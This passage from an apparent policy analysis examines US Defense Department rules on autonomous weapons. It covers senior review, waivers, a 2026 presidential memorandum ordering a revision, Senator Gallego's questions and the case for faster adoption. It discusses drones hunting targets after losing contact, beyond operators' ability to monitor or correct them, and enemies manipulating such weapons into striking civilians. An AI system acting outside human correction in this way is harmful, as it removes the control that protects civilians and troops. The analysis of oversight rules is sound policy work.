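The unit could try the update on a test range without a fielding approval, but loading it on combat-ready munitions would count as fielding. If the department paid for the work, the approval required before formal development could also apply.

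The commander of US forces in the region cannot authorize the update alone. Paragraph 2.12.c requires combatant commanders to ensure that weapons are not "employed or modified to operate" outside their exemptions without specific approval. Because the rule covers modification as well as use, a unit breaks it by changing the munitions to hunt by themselves without that approval, even if it has not yet launched any. The 2012 directive contained almost the same rule.

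The commander still has several options.

- The three officials could review the munition quickly. They would want to know what the five wrong attacks hit, and whether the trials had included fishing boats.
- The Vice Chairman or one of the under secretaries could ask for a waiver. This is the sort of case the waiver seems meant for, with a war under way and a weapon failing for a known reason.
- Engineers could write a narrower update that lets a munition finish an attack on a target its operator has already chosen. The munition would stay semi-autonomous and need no senior review, but this would do nothing for the 60 that lose contact earlier.

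Even with a waiver, the service would have to complete a legal review of the modification, test it and certify that operators understood the new mode. The Pentagon would also have to report the waiver to Congress. Under pressure, the service would probably keep the tests short, and no outside official would have to verify the results before the munitions flew.

The search mode could easily outlast the war. The directive puts no end date on a waiver, so the munitions could return to storage with the mode still installed, and the next unit might receive them without knowing why it was there. The Deputy Secretary could prevent this by making the waiver expire after, say, 90 days and requiring a review before anyone used the mode again.

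The rules on modification give less protection if only an operating procedure stops a drone from attacking by itself, as Just Security suggests may be partly true of Anduril's Altius. In wartime, an order or a new setting could then allow it to do so. Without a code change, nothing might trigger new tests, and the rule for combatant commanders would be the main barrier. This is a strong practical reason to send a drone with an unused autonomous mode to review before fielding.

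### The revision that the White House ordered

The whole procedure may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated directive. It also requires annual reviews of the directive after that.

No revised text appears to be public. News and web searches on December 6, 2026 found neither a new version nor a report that the department had issued one. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version on August 13, but that was three weeks before the deadline.

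The department more likely missed its deadline than issued a revision without publishing it. An unpublished revision is possible, since the same list includes directives that only people with a department certificate can open, among them one on countering small drones. But in 2023 the department announced the update in a press release and published the full text. It would also have to notify the defense committees of a revision within 30 days, so some members of Congress would know. The memorandum does not suspend the old directive in the meantime, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

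Nobody outside the government can yet say whether the new version of the directive will keep the senior review, change the exemptions or restore the 2012 rule on lost communications.

### What the memorandum asks for

The memorandum mentions none of those three subjects and gives few clues about them. It says that the update should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and that the directive should fit the administration's wider AI policy. That policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Officials could therefore quote it in support of either abolishing the senior review or keeping it.

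The definition of "controllability" may cause the most trouble. It means being able to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link, so a strict reading of the memorandum would bar drones from hunting for targets while jammed. Many supporters of faster adoption want drones to do this. The drafters may have meant only that people should be able to control a system under normal conditions, or to correct its software between flights, so the revised directive would have to make the intended meaning clear.

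The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a manufacturer from adding a new targeting mode to drones in the field through an unapproved software update. But the memorandum does not specify who must approve such changes, so the office that buys the drones could approve them.

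The memorandum sets stricter limits on one kind of waiver than the directive sets on waivers of the senior review. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new AI policy. Exceptions can last no more than one year, and agency heads must report them to the White House within 30 days. The revised directive could easily include similar limits.

EPIC, a privacy group, was harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), writing that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties while speeding up the use of AI. For autonomous weapons, the title's phrase "removing guardrails" goes further than the memorandum, which orders a revision of the directive without specifying which safeguards should stay. The department could therefore remove some of them.

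A yearly review would help keep the directive current. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated six months after the government wrote it. But developing a weapon can take longer than a year, so officials might approve a drone's development under one version of the directive and judge the finished drone under another. Manufacturers would then have to guess at the rules. The department could avoid most of this problem by reviewing the text every year but changing the definitions only when it had a good reason.

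The revision also needs to account for the Pentagon's reorganization. Paragraph 2.9 lists the organizations that must submit weapons for review. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is not on that list, but it may gain the power to buy its own drones. Its planners were due to discuss such powers with Congress by December 31, 2026, according to Vincent.

### Gallego's questions

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth on June 12, a week after the memorandum, and asked for answers by June 26. He feared that a hurried revision would weaken safeguards and lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians.

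Two of his six questions directly concerned those attacks. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether from weapons or from AI systems that recommend targets, and what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked who in the department was responsible for reducing civilian harm from these systems, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Replicator's successor, had its own staff for this.

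The other three questions concerned enemies and allies. Had the department assessed whether adversaries might use accidents with autonomous weapons to deprive the United States of access to foreign bases and airspace? How would it balance speed against the risk that an enemy would manipulate a weapon into hitting the wrong people? And had it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory?

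Gallego's argument about bases is particularly relevant to Replicator because short-range drones have to launch from near the fight, which in the western Pacific often means from an ally's territory. If an enemy could trick one drone into killing civilians there, the host government might ground all of them. An enemy might find that cheaper than shooting them down. Gallego gave no evidence that any country was planning this, and in his letter he asked the department for an assessment.

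An honest answer to the question about briefing allies might also have shown whether the United States had fielded any autonomous weapons abroad, which officials have avoided saying. Gallego did not ask how many weapons had gone through the senior review or received a waiver, though those numbers would have been easier to compare with the department's duties under the directive.

He told NOTUS about a week later that he had received no reply, though his deadline had not yet passed. He also said that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. NOTUS linked the wider concern to an American strike that mistakenly hit a girls' school in Iran, reportedly because of outdated data. That case supports his question about systems that recommend targets, but it is less relevant to the senior review, which would not have checked whether a list of buildings was up to date.

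### The case for speed

The administration argues that earlier governments "imposed undue bureaucracy" on military AI while competitors kept developing autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. According to the White House, AI can protect American troops and make attacks more precise, so delay also puts lives at risk. The Pentagon has made a similar argument about drone defense. A spokesperson for its counter-drone task force told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" when the threat moves fast.

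Bondar and Mande of CSIS make a more detailed case for the yearly review, beginning with the danger to people. When the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran on April 2, 2026, it used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue the crew of two. This is a good argument for uncrewed aircraft, but it does not show that they should choose their own targets, because a remotely piloted drone also has no crew to rescue.

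Their argument about learning is better. They write that Russia learns from every fight in which it uses autonomous drones, and that the United States cannot learn as quickly "by deliberating". They want American forces to gain experience in training and exercises before the next war. The current directive already allows much of this without a fielding approval. A unit can find out how an autonomous drone behaves and where it fails before the three officials decide whether to allow it in combat. The results would also give those officials better evidence than the manufacturer's promises.

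No official seems to have publicly named a weapon that the senior review delayed, and the waiver is available in a real emergency. Supporters of a faster process would have a stronger case if they could show that manufacturers leave useful functions out of their drones to avoid the review, or that services lose months deciding whether a drone needs it. Both claims are plausible, and the department could check the second against the records that services are supposed to keep of their exemptions.

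Horowitz told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had drafted the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about another revision, because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he saw a chance for Congress to write into law a requirement for human judgment over the use of force.

Congress had two drafts before it in June. The Senate committee's bill contained detailed rules, and the Arms Control Association considered its passage uncertain. The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on June 5, the day of the president's memorandum. That version would also require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the decisions to the Pentagon.
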